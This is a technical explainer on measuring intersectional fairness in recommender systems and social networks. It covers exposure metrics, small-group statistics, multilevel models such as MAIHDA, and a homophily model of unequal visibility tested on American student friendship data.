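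Measures based on average exposure can miss concentration within a group. Suppose one of the 50 minority women on the invented platform receives 5,000 impressions, the other 49 receive none, and every other creator receives 100. Minority women then average 100 impressions, the same as everyone else, so AWRF and the worst-case ratio both give perfect scores, as does differential fairness if the auditor applies it to average exposure. The auditor could detect the problem with the stochastic difference between minority women and everyone else, which is −0.96. Differential fairness would also work if the auditor applied it to an outcome such as "at least 50 impressions this week", which 2% of minority women achieve, compared with 100% of other creators.

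But the stochastic difference doesn't measure the size of each person's shortfall. If everyone else had 100 impressions, it would be −1 whether every minority woman had 99 or only one. It also counts ties as neutral, so it can be close to zero on a platform where most accounts have no visibility, even if nearly all the successful accounts belong to one group. An auditor who reports each group's mean, median and stochastic difference from everyone else will catch most of the disparities that any one of these measures would miss.

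### Users who receive recommendations

Recommendations can disadvantage the users who receive them as well as the people who want to be seen, for example if a job site suggests good vacancies to some users and poor ones to others. To measure this, researchers hide some of each user's later choices, ask the system for recommendations and check whether the hidden items appear. A common score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), adds the position weights of the correct recommendations and divides by the highest total possible. It is 1 for a perfect list and 0 if nothing in the list is correct. Ling and Ziani (2026) point out in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* that a system that learns about each combined group separately has little data on the rarest ones, which is a reason to expect lower scores for small groups.

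Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured how such gaps change as researchers add attributes. They used three public datasets:

- film ratings from MovieLens, with users grouped by gender, age and whether they worked
- job applications, grouped by degree, years of experience and field of study
- listening histories from the music site Last.fm, grouped by gender, age and continent

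Four small open language models from 2024 (Llama, Qwen, GLM and Ministral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) each recommended ten items per user. Each model ran once with only the user's history and once with the history plus the three attributes. Adding the attributes generally made little difference to accuracy or fairness.

The researchers then took one of the better performers, GLM-4-9B without the attributes, and grouped its users by one attribute, by two and by all three. They measured inequality between the groups' scores with the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index. The last two come from research on incomes and run from 0, when everyone is equal, to 1. Fairness between groups worsened as the researchers grouped users by more attributes. They see this as a reason to consider intersectionality in evaluations.

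### How much of the worsening comes from having more groups

Some of it was bound to happen. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the formula that splits the Atkinson index into two parts:

1 − A(individuals) = [1 − A(between groups)] × [1 − A(within groups)]

The left-hand side does not depend on the grouping, so when researchers split a group, any differences between its parts move from the within-group term to the between-group term. The between-group index can therefore rise or stay the same but cannot fall, whichever model they test. *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions* (Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues, 2005) makes the same point about incomes.

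The standard deviation and the Gini index of the group averages have no such guarantee, because the study counts every group equally whatever its size. They still tend to rise as attributes are added, because the groups get smaller and the average score of seven people varies more by chance than the average of 250. The thesis lists the size of every combined group, and some are very small. The film data include two women over 50 who did not work, and the music data include one woman aged 25 to 49 from Africa. In the job data, only about 28 of the 523 users received a correct recommendation, so at least eight of the 36 groups had to score zero, however fair the model was.

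If *N* users belong to *G* groups that have nothing to do with recommendation quality, chance differences between the groups will still account, on average, for (*G* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variance in scores. The study's F-statistics, which compare variation between groups with variation within them, give the actual share for GLM-4-9B.

| Data | Users | Combined groups | Median group size | Share expected by chance | Actual share |
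|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 31 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 7 | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 59 | 0.17% | 0.37% |

For films, the groups differed less than random groups of the same sizes typically would, and for jobs they differed about as much, so small numbers are enough to explain the gaps between combined groups in both cases. In the music data, group membership does seem to matter. Its share of the variance is twice what chance would produce, and the other seven runs on the same data also exceeded chance, most by a wider margin. That share is still under half a percent, but one small group could have a serious shortfall, because the measure gives small groups little weight. The worst quarter of the music groups averaged 0.24, against 0.46 for all users, but five of the 29 groups had three members or fewer.

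To compare groupings with different numbers of groups, Elbers and colleagues divide the inequality between groups by the maximum possible with the same incomes and the same number and sizes of groups. Their main version of this maximum also keeps the groups in their actual order from poorest to richest. Differences between racial or ethnic groups accounted for about 16% of total inequality in both Brazil and Panama, but they were 20% of the possible maximum in Brazil and 36% in Panama.

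An auditor could use the same ratio to compare an audit of 4 groups with one of 40, although the ratio does not remove the effect of chance. Elbers and colleagues considered testing whether a random allocation of incomes could explain the differences between groups, but in national household surveys it almost never could. In an audit with a few hundred users, chance often can explain the differences, so the test is worth doing. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the users many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

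The same problem affects groups of items in the TREC results. In 2022 the organisers combined nine properties of each article, including its subject's gender and occupation and the first letter of its title, into more than 11 million possible groups. The best system in the main task had an AWRF of about 0.94 for gender and 0.50 for all the properties together. Merging groups can never increase the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so if the targets are consistent, AWRF for all the properties together cannot be higher than for any single property. A list of 500 articles can also cover only a tiny fraction of the 11 million groups.

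A second task in the same track scored systems by the squared distance between actual and target exposure, where lower is better. The best system scored 15.2 for gender and 1.1 for all attributes combined. Dividing exposure among many groups makes each squared difference tiny, so the lower combined score doesn't by itself show greater fairness. Scores for different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable on either measure, and an auditor who wants to know whether combined groups fare worse should look at the groups' own averages.

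### Differences between individuals

Rampisela and colleagues found larger gaps between individuals than between groups on every measure and dataset. For films, the Gini index was 0.13 across the 12 combined groups and 0.71 across individual users. For music, it was 0.16 and 0.46. By the Atkinson formula, inequality was about 0.63 within the film groups and 0.015 between them. They conclude that a system can be quite fair to groups and much less fair to individuals, and they recommend reporting both kinds of fairness.

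Individual scores also depend heavily on chance. In the film data, 62% of users scored zero because none of their ten recommendations was correct. That alone would make the Gini index 0.62, even if all the other users had identical scores. Many of those with zero might have scored well on a different list of ten, or with different hidden films. To find out whether the same people are consistently served badly, researchers would need to score several lists for each user and compare the averages.

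## Estimating gaps when some groups are small

Chance affects group averages as well as individual scores, and it affects small groups most. In the dilution example, 50 minority women average 60 impressions and the other 950 creators average 100. These are the true averages, but an auditor sees only one week's figures, which also depend on whose posts happened to become popular. Suppose impressions have a standard deviation of 200 within every group, about twice the overall average. This is plausible on a platform where most creators get little attention and a few get a lot.

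### What 50 people can show

Chance typically shifts a group's average by about its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. For the 50 minority women, this is 200/√50, or about 28 impressions. The average of the other 950 creators also varies slightly by chance, so the standard error of the gap is about 29. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. An auditor who observed a shortfall of 40 impressions would therefore report an interval from a shortfall of 97 to an advantage of 17, and could not rule out equal treatment.

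The test's power, its chance of detecting a real gap, is 28% here. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take about 200 minority women if the auditor knew everyone else's average exactly, or about 250 if they were compared with 950 others. The comparison of all women with all men, whose averages differ by only 5 impressions, has a power of 7%. Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the gap. An observed gap for minority women would have to be at least 57 impressions to count as significant, and such gaps would average about 75, nearly twice the true gap.

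The interaction is harder to estimate because it combines four uncertain averages. On the additive scale, its standard error is

200 × √(1/50 + 1/150 + 1/350 + 1/450) ≈ 36

The true interaction is −40, so the power is only 20%. Recruiting more minority women would raise the power, but even with an unlimited number of them, the other three groups would keep the standard error at 22 and the power below 50%.

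Some groups are small even in complete records. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, assembled a census of 5,670 computer science professors at all 178 American departments that grant doctorates in the subject. About 20% were women, 13% belonged to racial minorities and 13 people were non-binary. If race and gender were unrelated, the census would include about 150 women from all the racial minorities combined, and one or two non-binary people from those minorities. An auditor with a census knows the exact gap between these particular people, but still needs the standard error to judge whether the system disadvantages the group or a few members were simply unlucky.

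For yes-or-no outcomes, some groups are too small for a test to detect any disadvantage. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many members of a group a system must reject before a test at the 5% level can detect a disadvantage. If the system rejects half the population, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of the population, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size the system must reject all of them. Rankings often resemble the second case. If only a tenth of creators reach the first page of results, a group of 30 could be missing from it entirely and the test would not detect a disadvantage.

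Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing fixed thresholds with a test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard large-sample formula when there are at least 30 acceptances and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group, and a Bayesian calculation otherwise. On benchmark data, a rule that flagged any gap above 10 percentage points missed a significant gap in a large group. For one small group, the rule found a violation in about half of 20 random splits of the data, while the test gave the same result every time. That consistency is only weak evidence for the test, since a test with little power will nearly always find no violation. Like the optimist described by Himmelreich and colleagues, someone using the test presumes that the system is fair until the data show otherwise.

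### Why the worst gap grows with the number of groups

Chance can also produce gaps between groups that have the same expected outcome. Suppose every creator has the same expected number of impressions, and an auditor divides the 1,000 creators into equal groups and reports the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. On average, this difference will be about 2.1 standard errors with 4 groups and 3.9 with 24. The standard error also grows as the groups shrink, from 13 impressions for groups of 250 to 31 for groups of about 42, so the expected difference rises from 26 impressions to 121. With 24 groups, the lowest average would be about 40 and the highest about 160, giving a worst-case ratio of 0.25 when the true ratio is 1.

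Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects every common summary of group differences they examined, including the worst-case gap and ratio. They suggest using the variance of the group averages, because its bias has a simple form:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor calculates the variance of the observed group averages, subtracts the average squared standard error, and replaces any negative result with zero. In the dilution example, the true variance of the four averages is 400 and the average squared standard error is 317, so the auditor should expect an observed variance of about 717, nearly half of which is noise.

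Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often compute them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Each draw adds noise to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much as in the single correction. They simulated 100 groups with identical true performance 1,000 times. The 95% intervals never included the true variance of zero without a correction or with the single correction, but more than 99% did with the double correction. When the groups' true performance differed, 93% to 95% of the double-corrected intervals included the true variance, compared with 10% to 15% of the uncorrected ones.

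Lum and colleagues then trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model recognised high earners better in some racial groups and age groups than in others, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Variance has a weakness in intersectional audits, though, because it changes little when only one group among many is treated badly. If one group among 40 falls 40 impressions short and the rest are equal, the true variance is only 40, compared with 400 if there were four groups.

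### More people or more weeks

The most direct remedy is to collect more data on the small groups. An auditor who surveys a large platform can contact every minority woman but only a fraction of majority men. To calculate averages for broader groups, such as all women, the auditor weights people so that each combined group counts in proportion to its real size. The extra recruits must be typical of their group. Finding minority women through popular hashtags, for example, would select the most visible ones and hide part of the gap.

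If the data already include all 50 minority women, the auditor can add more weeks, but this reduces only the error that comes from week-to-week variation. Suppose half the variance reflects lasting differences between creators. Ten weeks of data would lower the standard error from 28 to 21, and no number of weeks could lower it below 20. An auditor who treated the same 50 women over ten weeks as 500 separate people would wrongly calculate a standard error of 9. Pooling weeks also assumes that the platform's algorithm and the group of creators stayed the same. If the least visible minority women quit after a month, the gap will appear to close.

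The same mistake can produce a false interaction. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues reanalysed tests of five commercial speech recognition systems in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The data contained 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. When the researchers treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, they found separate effects of race and gender but no evidence of an interaction. They concluded that the data supported additive harms, and left open whether race and gender also interact.

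### Borrowing information from other groups

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, estimates a small group's average partly from the other groups. It combines the group's observed average with the average that its separate attributes predict:

estimate = *R* × observed average + (1 − *R*) × predicted average

*R* = *V*ᵇ / (*V*ᵇ + *V*ʷ/*n*)

Here *n* is the group's size, *V*ʷ is the variance between people within groups, and *V*ᵇ is the variance of the groups' true averages around their predictions. *R*, the reliability, is close to 1 for a large group and close to 0 for a very small one. Statisticians call the pull towards the prediction shrinkage. The model can instead pull every group towards a single overall average. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) prefer the prediction based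 on attributes because it is likely to be closer to the group's true average.

Shrinkage usually improves accuracy across the groups as a whole, since many extreme averages in small groups are due to chance. But the model pulls each group's estimate towards a prediction that assumes no interaction, which is a problem for an intersectional audit. Suppose the auditor in the dilution example observes exactly the true averages and fits the model in two standard ways.

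| Group | Members | True average | Restricted maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 50 | 60 | 80 | 85 |
| Minority men | 150 | 100 | 93 | 92 |
| Majority women | 350 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Majority men | 450 | 100 | 102 | 103 |
| Interaction | | −40 | −8 | 0 |

Restricted maximum likelihood keeps about a fifth of the interaction, and ordinary maximum likelihood removes it completely. Both spread the minority women's shortfall across women and minority creators generally, so minority men wrongly appear to be at a disadvantage. This shrinkage is reasonable, because an interaction of 40 with a standard error of 36 could easily be due to chance. But anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that two separate, mild penalties explained all the gaps.

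Four groups give the model very little information about how much groups usually deviate from their predictions. More groups would solve that problem, but the model would still understate an unusually large deviation. If most groups deviate by around 10 impressions, the reliability for a group of 50 is 0.11, and the model shrinks a deviation of 40 to about 4. The formula assumes that all deviations come from one bell-shaped distribution, and a group that an institution has singled out, as GM did with Black women before 1964, does not fit that assumption.

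Other forms of shrinkage have the same tendency. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-level Models Using the Survey-Weighted Pseudo-Posterior* (2025) tested a more elaborate model, with separate terms for single attributes, pairs and triples, on American survey data. The model pulled most effects for combinations towards zero, which the paper describes as a limit on automatic adjustment. Bashir writes in *Social Science & Medicine* that shrunken estimates are unbiased only for a hypothetical population described by the model. An auditor who wants to know about these particular 50 women should therefore publish their observed average next to the shrunken one.

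### MAIHDA and its variance shares

Health researchers have turned this kind of model into a standard procedure called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). Researchers in other fields have since adopted it. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), for instance, used it to compare the physics results of 19 groups of students that American statistics usually combine as "Asian". An auditor would carry it out as follows.

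1. Assign every person to a combined group.
2. Fit a model with no attributes, which divides the total variance into a part between groups and a part within them. The share between groups is the variance partition coefficient (VPC).
3. Add each attribute separately, without interactions. The variance that remains between groups is what the additive pattern cannot explain. The proportional change in variance (PCV) is the percentage by which the between-group variance has fallen.
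4. Calculate each group's estimate, its additive prediction and the difference between them, with intervals.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the procedure with simulated blood sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups, defined by sex, race, education, income and age. The variance was 9.33 between groups and 90.26 within them, so the VPC was 9.4%. After they added the attributes to the model, the between-group variance fell to 0.80. The PCV was therefore 91%, with the remaining 9% of the between-group variance attributed to interactions.

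Evans and colleagues consider a VPC of 9.4% relatively large. Studies of people in different neighbourhoods, schools or workplaces often find VPCs below 5% and rarely find any above 10%. Some intersectional studies find much higher values. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers using multilevel analysis*, combined groups accounted for 23% of the variation in who had a regular provider. Age explained 48% of the variance between those groups, and gender explained 5%.

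The VPC can be low even when one group is at a serious disadvantage. In the dilution example, the variance between the four true averages is 400 and the variance within groups is 40,000, so the VPC is 1%, even though minority women lose 40% of their visibility. Evans and colleagues give the same warning and advise also looking at the range of the groups' averages.

A high PCV does not prove that separate penalties for each attribute caused the gap. In the dilution example, only minority women have a lower average. Yet if all four groups count equally, an additive pattern accounts for two thirds of the variation between their true averages. This happens because the minority women's low average pulls down the averages for women and for minority creators, and the model attributes those differences to gender and ethnicity.

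The VPC does have an advantage over the worst-case gap, which grows as auditors add groups. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used increasingly complex combinations of attributes to group more than 42,000 respondents to a survey on gender-based violence in European research organisations. The VPC had no significant relationship with the number of groups.

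Researchers still disagree about what MAIHDA reveals. Lizotte and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*. According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, they dispute the usual interpretation of its results as evidence about intersectional disadvantage. Wilkes and Karimi recommend conventional regression instead, and Evans, Borrell and Bell (2024) defend MAIHDA against them in *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*. The dilution example supports the critics on how to interpret additive and interaction effects, but it is no reason to avoid using the method to map many groups' averages.

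### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues developed an alternative that can also use information about circumstances, such as recording length or medical history. The analyst calculates each group's observed average and describes the group by a list of features: each of its attributes, its exact combination of attributes, and the typical circumstances of its members. A regression then predicts the averages from the features by minimising

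Σ (predicted − observed)² / (standard error)² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients)

Dividing by the squared standard error gives reliable averages more influence. The second term penalizes complexity. If λ is 0, the regression reproduces the observed averages, and if λ is very large, it gives every group the same estimate. The analyst chooses the value of λ that gives the best predictions on data held back from the fitting.

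Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of diabetes patients. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 admissions, divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender, and compared the estimates with the full data. In such a sample, 8 of the groups had fewer than 10 members, and only 6 patients were Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Structured regression was much more accurate than simple averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, but two older and simpler shrinkage methods did about as well. The new method's main advantages are that it can take circumstances into account and that there is a worked-out way to calculate its intervals. These intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and still included the true value about as often as they should.

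The penalty creates the same danger as other kinds of shrinkage, because it sets weakly supported coefficients to exactly zero and a small group's coefficient has little data to support it. Herlihy and colleagues found the individual coefficients too unstable to interpret, so they looked for an interaction by testing whether adding interaction terms to an unpenalised regression significantly improved its fit. With 50 minority women, that test has the same low power as before.

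### Testing many groups

If none of 40 groups is disadvantaged, testing each at the 5% level will produce two false findings on average. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the minority women in the example, the correction lowers power from 28% to 12% if they are one of five groups tested, and to 3% if they are one of 40.

When a table of every combination is used to find groups to investigate further, an auditor can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the groups it flags. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the *i*th with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, and flags the last group whose p-value falls below its limit, along with every group before it.

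Some statisticians would rely on shrinkage instead. The blog post *multilevel models multiple comparisons varying treatment effects* (2018) advises analysts to forget about false-positive rates, include more predictors in a multilevel model and accept that some questions will stay open. Evans and colleagues claim only that shrinkage partly overcomes the multiple-testing problem. Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using shrinkage in multilevel models to understand intersectionality*, caution that it does so only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in real data. For a few groups named in advance, the auditor would do better to test the observed gaps with a correction, because readers can see exactly what the correction did.

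### When people in one network are not independent

All the standard errors so far assume that one creator's impressions reveal nothing about another's. In a network they often do. Members of a community share followers and repost each other, and an algorithm may promote or bury their favourite topic as a whole. If communities have *m* members from the group, and the correlation between two of them is ρ, the variance of the group's average grows by a factor of

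1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose the 50 minority women belong to five communities, ten in each, with a correlation of 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the women provide as much information as 18 independent people, and the standard error of their average rises from 28 to 47.

Label permutation shuffles group labels among creators and so avoids the usual formula for standard errors. It also corrects for multiple testing if the auditor records the largest gap across all groups in each shuffle, measured in standard errors.

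However, a free shuffle scatters minority women across the network, when they may actually be concentrated in a few communities. The shuffled gaps then vary too little, so the test has the same error it was meant to avoid. Shuffling labels only within each community preserves the concentration, but it tests whether minority women are less visible than other members of their own communities. It will not detect a platform that makes those communities less visible as a whole. A significant result from either shuffle also does not establish an interaction, since a gap by gender or ethnicity alone could produce it. To test the interaction, the auditor can calculate the additive predictions, shuffle only the differences between them and the observed impressions, and add the shuffled differences back to the predictions before recalculating the interaction. This shuffle must also be done within communities.

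Resampling by community works for gaps between communities as well as within them. The auditor draws whole communities at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original network, and recalculates the gap from all their members. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated gaps is the standard error. This works well only with dozens of communities that have few ties to each other. With five, the standard error is unreliable, and a network with one dense core may have no sensible community boundaries. Data from a second, separate network would then help more than any adjustment.

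### What to report

An auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter. If the interval for the gap excludes zero, there is evidence of a gap. If the whole interval lies inside the chosen limits, there is evidence that no important gap exists. If it includes both zero and gaps large enough to matter, the result is "not measurable". Suppose the limit is 30 impressions in either direction, and the auditor again observes the true averages in the dilution example.

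| Group | Members | Gap from everyone else | 95% interval | Gap detectable with 80% power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 50 | −40 | −97 to +17 | 81 | Not measurable |
| Minority men | 150 | +2 | −32 to +37 | 50 | Not measurable |
| Majority women | 350 | +3 | −23 to +29 | 37 | No gap of 30 or more |
| Majority men | 450 | +4 | −21 to +29 | 36 | No gap of 30 or more |

These intervals assume that creators are independent, so a real report should widen them to account for dependence. They also assume the auditor classified everyone correctly. The table should include every group, however small, and if the auditor used a model, it should show the observed and shrunken averages side by side. Evans and colleagues recommend a similar online supplement. *A Multilevel Analysis of HIV Care Outcomes Across Age, Race, and Housing*, a study of American women veterans, kept the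 3 of its 17 groups that had fewer than 10 members in the analysis and included a warning about their estimates.

Herlihy and colleagues used the diabetes data to test whether the model missed high-risk patients more often in some groups than in others. They found no significant variation, but the intervals were very wide, so they concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question, not that the model served every group equally well. The court in *Moore* could likewise have called a shortfall of two promotions inconclusive.

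## How connection preferences create unequal visibility before any algorithm acts

When a gap in visibility is too large to be chance, part of it may predate the algorithm. Homophily alone can leave members of small groups with fewer followers. In *Intersectional inequalities in social ties* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues calculated this effect with a mathematical model of networks whose members have several attributes at once.

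### One coin toss for each attribute

The model starts from a population table, which lists the share of people in each combined group. Each attribute also has a preference matrix, a table of the probabilities that a member of one group will accept a member of another as far as that attribute is concerned. An interactive explainer from the researchers' institute, Complexity Science Hub's *planets of disparity two*, pictures each meeting as a series of coin tosses. When two people meet, the first tosses one biased coin per attribute and connects to the second only if every coin lands heads. The probability of a tie is therefore the product of the preferences:

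H(*s*, *r*) = *h*₁(*s*, *r*) × *h*₂(*s*, *r*) × …

H(*s*, *r*) is the probability that a member of group *s* connects to a member of group *r*, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the preferences on each attribute. Everyone meets everyone else, so a member of group *r* can expect an in-degree of

λ(*r*) = *N* × Σ *F*(*s*) × H(*s*, *r*)

where *N* is the number of people in the network, *F*(*s*) is the share of them in group *s*, and the sum runs over all the combined groups.

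A hypothetical network has 100 people, of whom 20 belong to an ethnic minority and 40 are women. Gender and ethnicity are uncorrelated, so 8 of the 20 minority members are women. On each attribute, everyone accepts their own group with probability 0.8 and the other group with probability 0.2. A minority woman can expect 8 × 0.64 = 5.1 followers among minority women, who match her on both attributes. She can also expect 12 × 0.16 = 1.9 among minority men, 32 × 0.16 = 5.1 among majority women and 48 × 0.04 = 1.9 among majority men, for a total of 14.1. The formula counts her among her own potential followers, which changes little. The same calculation for the other groups gives the following table.

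| Group | People | Expected followers |
|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 8 | 14.1 |
| Minority men | 12 | 17.9 |
| Majority women | 32 | 29.9 |
| Majority men | 48 | 38.1 |

Everyone in this network favours their own group equally strongly, and nobody is biased against women or the minority in particular. Majority men are the most visible because there are more of them.

The disadvantages of being a woman and belonging to the minority multiply. Minority men have 47% as many followers as majority men, majority women have 79%, and minority women have 37%, which is 0.47 × 0.79. In absolute numbers, minority men have 20.2 fewer followers than majority men and majority women have 8.2 fewer, which adds up to 28.3, but minority women have only 24.0 fewer. An auditor who added the gaps would expect minority women to have 9.8 followers and would report that the two disadvantages partly offset each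 other. Multiplying the ratios gives exactly the right number. By either method, minority women have the fewest followers.

A modest gap in average connections can still determine who reaches the top of a ranking. On one of the explainer's imaginary planets, 46 cats and 54 dogs prefer their own species, and no other attribute matters. With a preference of 0.8 for their own species and 0.2 for the other, dogs would average about 52 connections and cats about 48. Yet dogs take nine of the top ten places in the explainer's ranking.

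Multiplying the preferences assumes that people weigh several attributes at once in a particular way. *The hidden architecture of connections* (Martin-Gutierrez, Cartier van Dissel and Karimi, 2024) compared this product rule with other rules on high school friendship networks, using a statistical method that rewards a good fit and penalises needless complexity, and the product rule did best. The published version is called *A simple preference aggregation rule explains how multidimensional identities shape social networks*.

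### What changes when the attributes are correlated

The ratios multiply exactly only because gender and ethnicity are uncorrelated in this network. They are correlated on the invented platform of the earlier sections: out of every 100 creators, 5 are minority women, 15 minority men, 35 majority women and 45 majority men. With the same preferences, these groups would have 13, 19, 31 and 37 followers, respectively. Compared with majority men, minority men would have 18 fewer followers, majority women 6 fewer, and minority women 24 fewer, which is exactly the sum of the other two gaps. An auditor who measures gaps as differences in followers would therefore report an interaction of +4.3 followers in the first network and none in the second, although people have the same preferences in both.

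The in-degree formula explains why. If *h* is the probability of accepting one's own group on either attribute, and 1 − *h* the probability of accepting the other group, then

interaction = *N* × (2*h* − 1)² × (*A* − *B*)

where *A* is the combined share of minority women and majority men, and *B* is the combined share of minority men and majority women. In the first network, *A* is 56% and *B* is 44%. On the invented platform both are 50%. When more than half the people are minority men or majority women, the interaction turns negative and minority women have fewer followers than the additive forecast.

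Consolidation, the correlation between two attributes, can also cause a single-attribute audit to miss the disadvantage. Suppose 45 of the 100 people are women and 45 belong to the minority, but only 5 are minority women. An employer that recruits minority men for one kind of job and majority women for another could end up with this workforce. The next table compares it with a population that has the same numbers of women and minority members but no correlation between the two attributes.

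| Group | People, uncorrelated | Followers | People, correlated | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 20 | 22.1 | 5 | 16.6 |
| Minority men | 25 | 24.9 | 40 | 30.4 |
| Majority women | 25 | 24.9 | 40 | 30.4 |
| Majority men | 30 | 28.1 | 15 | 22.6 |
| All women | 45 | 23.6 | 45 | 28.9 |
| All men | 55 | 26.7 | 55 | 28.3 |

In the correlated population, women have slightly more followers on average than men, and the ethnic minority has more than the majority by the same margin. But minority women have 45% fewer followers than either minority men or majority women. Those two groups do well because each has 40 members who match on both attributes, while a minority woman has only a handful of such matches. Majority men also have fewer followers than those two groups, although they belong to the larger group on each attribute.

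Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues found this pattern in one of their simulated populations, under both strong homophily and strong heterophily, a preference for people who differ from oneself. Under heterophily, minority men and majority women connect mainly to each other because they differ on both attributes, and both groups are large. They also prove that surprises of this kind require correlated attributes. If two yes-or-no attributes are uncorrelated and people are equally homophilic on both, the group combining the two majorities always comes first and the group combining the two minorities always comes last.

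### Simple, emergent and nonlinear intersectionality

The researchers distinguish three meanings of "intersectional" that people often confuse. Simple intersectionality means that the size of an inequality changes when people care about several attributes instead of one. If people in the uncorrelated network of 8, 12, 32 and 48 cared only about gender, women would average 44 followers and men 56, a ratio of 0.79. When people care about ethnicity too, both averages fall, but the ratio stays at 0.79. The stochastic difference, which compares a random woman with a random man, changes from about −0.77 to about −0.47. This is because each gender now contains both well-connected and poorly connected ethnic groups, so the two ranges of follower counts overlap more.

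Emergent intersectionality is a pattern that cannot occur with only one attribute, such as women and the minority both being ahead while minority women are behind. In another simulated population, a group with 18% of the people has more ties than a group with 31% at most levels of homophily. The smaller group shares an attribute with the largest group, which has 51% of the people, while the 31% group does not. Sources differ on the boundary between simple and emergent intersectionality. Complexity Science Hub uses "simple" for a case where cats move from behind dogs to ahead of them after a second attribute is added, but the preprint lists changes from disadvantage to advantage as emergent.

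Inequality is nonlinearly intersectional when no fixed weights would let an auditor predict the gap between minority women and everyone else from the single-attribute gaps. The weights may depend on the population table, which the auditor knows, but not on people's preferences.

As with exposure, the gap between women and men is a weighted average of the gaps between combined groups, so an auditor can calculate it from those gaps and the population table.

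The reverse calculation fails because single-attribute gaps include comparisons that do not involve minority women. The gap between minority women and everyone else compares them with minority men, majority women and majority men. The gender gap includes a comparison of majority women with majority men, and the ethnic gap includes one of minority men with majority men. Each of these two comparisons appears in only one gap, so no weighting of the gaps can cancel them. The comparison of majority women with minority men could cancel because it appears in both gaps with opposite signs. The preprint supports this by fitting straight lines to simulated inequalities, which fit almost perfectly for some combined groups and poorly for others.

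"Nonlinear" therefore means that single-attribute gaps do not contain enough information, without implying that people with two disadvantages are worse off than the sum of those disadvantages would suggest.

### Friendships among American students

To test the model, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues used the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health. In 1994 and 1995, students in 84 communities received a list of everyone at their school and could name up to five male and five female friends. The analysis uses the grade, race and gender of 41,880 students in 70 communities. It excludes students with missing answers and any grade, racial or gender group with fewer than 20 people in a network. Only 3% of respondents named ten friends, so the limit probably hid little of the difference in popularity.

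Among racial groups, white students had the largest advantage in nominations and Black students the largest disadvantage. The researchers attribute this to homophily and to white students being the largest group in many schools. The gender and age gaps came from uneven preferences between groups, not from group size. Both boys and girls preferred their own gender, but girls had an advantage because boys were more willing to name girls than girls were to name boys. Older students had an advantage because younger students looked up to them and named them more often than older students named younger ones.

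Some combined groups departed from these trends. White girls were ahead in almost every grade. Black boys had a slight advantage on average in the 8th and 12th grades, even though they belonged to the most disadvantaged racial group and the disadvantaged gender. According to the Complexity Science Hub's press release, *Double Disadvantage Hurts More Than Twice as Much*, Black girls and Asian boys had among the fewest connections. Black girls had fewer than Black boys and far fewer than white girls.

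Girls were ahead of boys among white students but behind them among Black students. If this reversal is not due to chance, race and gender interact on any scale of measurement. An audit by gender alone would have shown girls doing well.

The press release also says the model predicted the patterns of inequality "with about 92% accuracy". In the preprint, 92% is the share of variance the model explains in the gaps for single-attribute groups, such as all girls or all Black students in a school. It does not measure how well the model predicts the position of Black girls. The abstract of *Intersectional inequalities in social ties* gives no percentage and says the model's formulas reproduce the empirical patterns "with remarkable accuracy".

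A model can explain a high share of the variance and still predict gaps that are consistently too large. The observed gaps were only about two thirds the size of the predicted ones. The preprint calls this a slight overestimate and suggests that the model may leave out something that reduces inequality, such as triadic closure, the tendency of people with a friend in common to become friends. The overestimate is possibly also due to the model giving everyone in a combined group the same expected number of nominations. Real students in the same group probably vary more than the model assumes, and a wider spread brings the stochastic difference closer to zero even if the averages are right.

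The researchers also estimated the preferences from the same nominations they then predicted, which explains part of the close fit. A harder test would use preferences estimated from one set of schools to predict the gaps in another.

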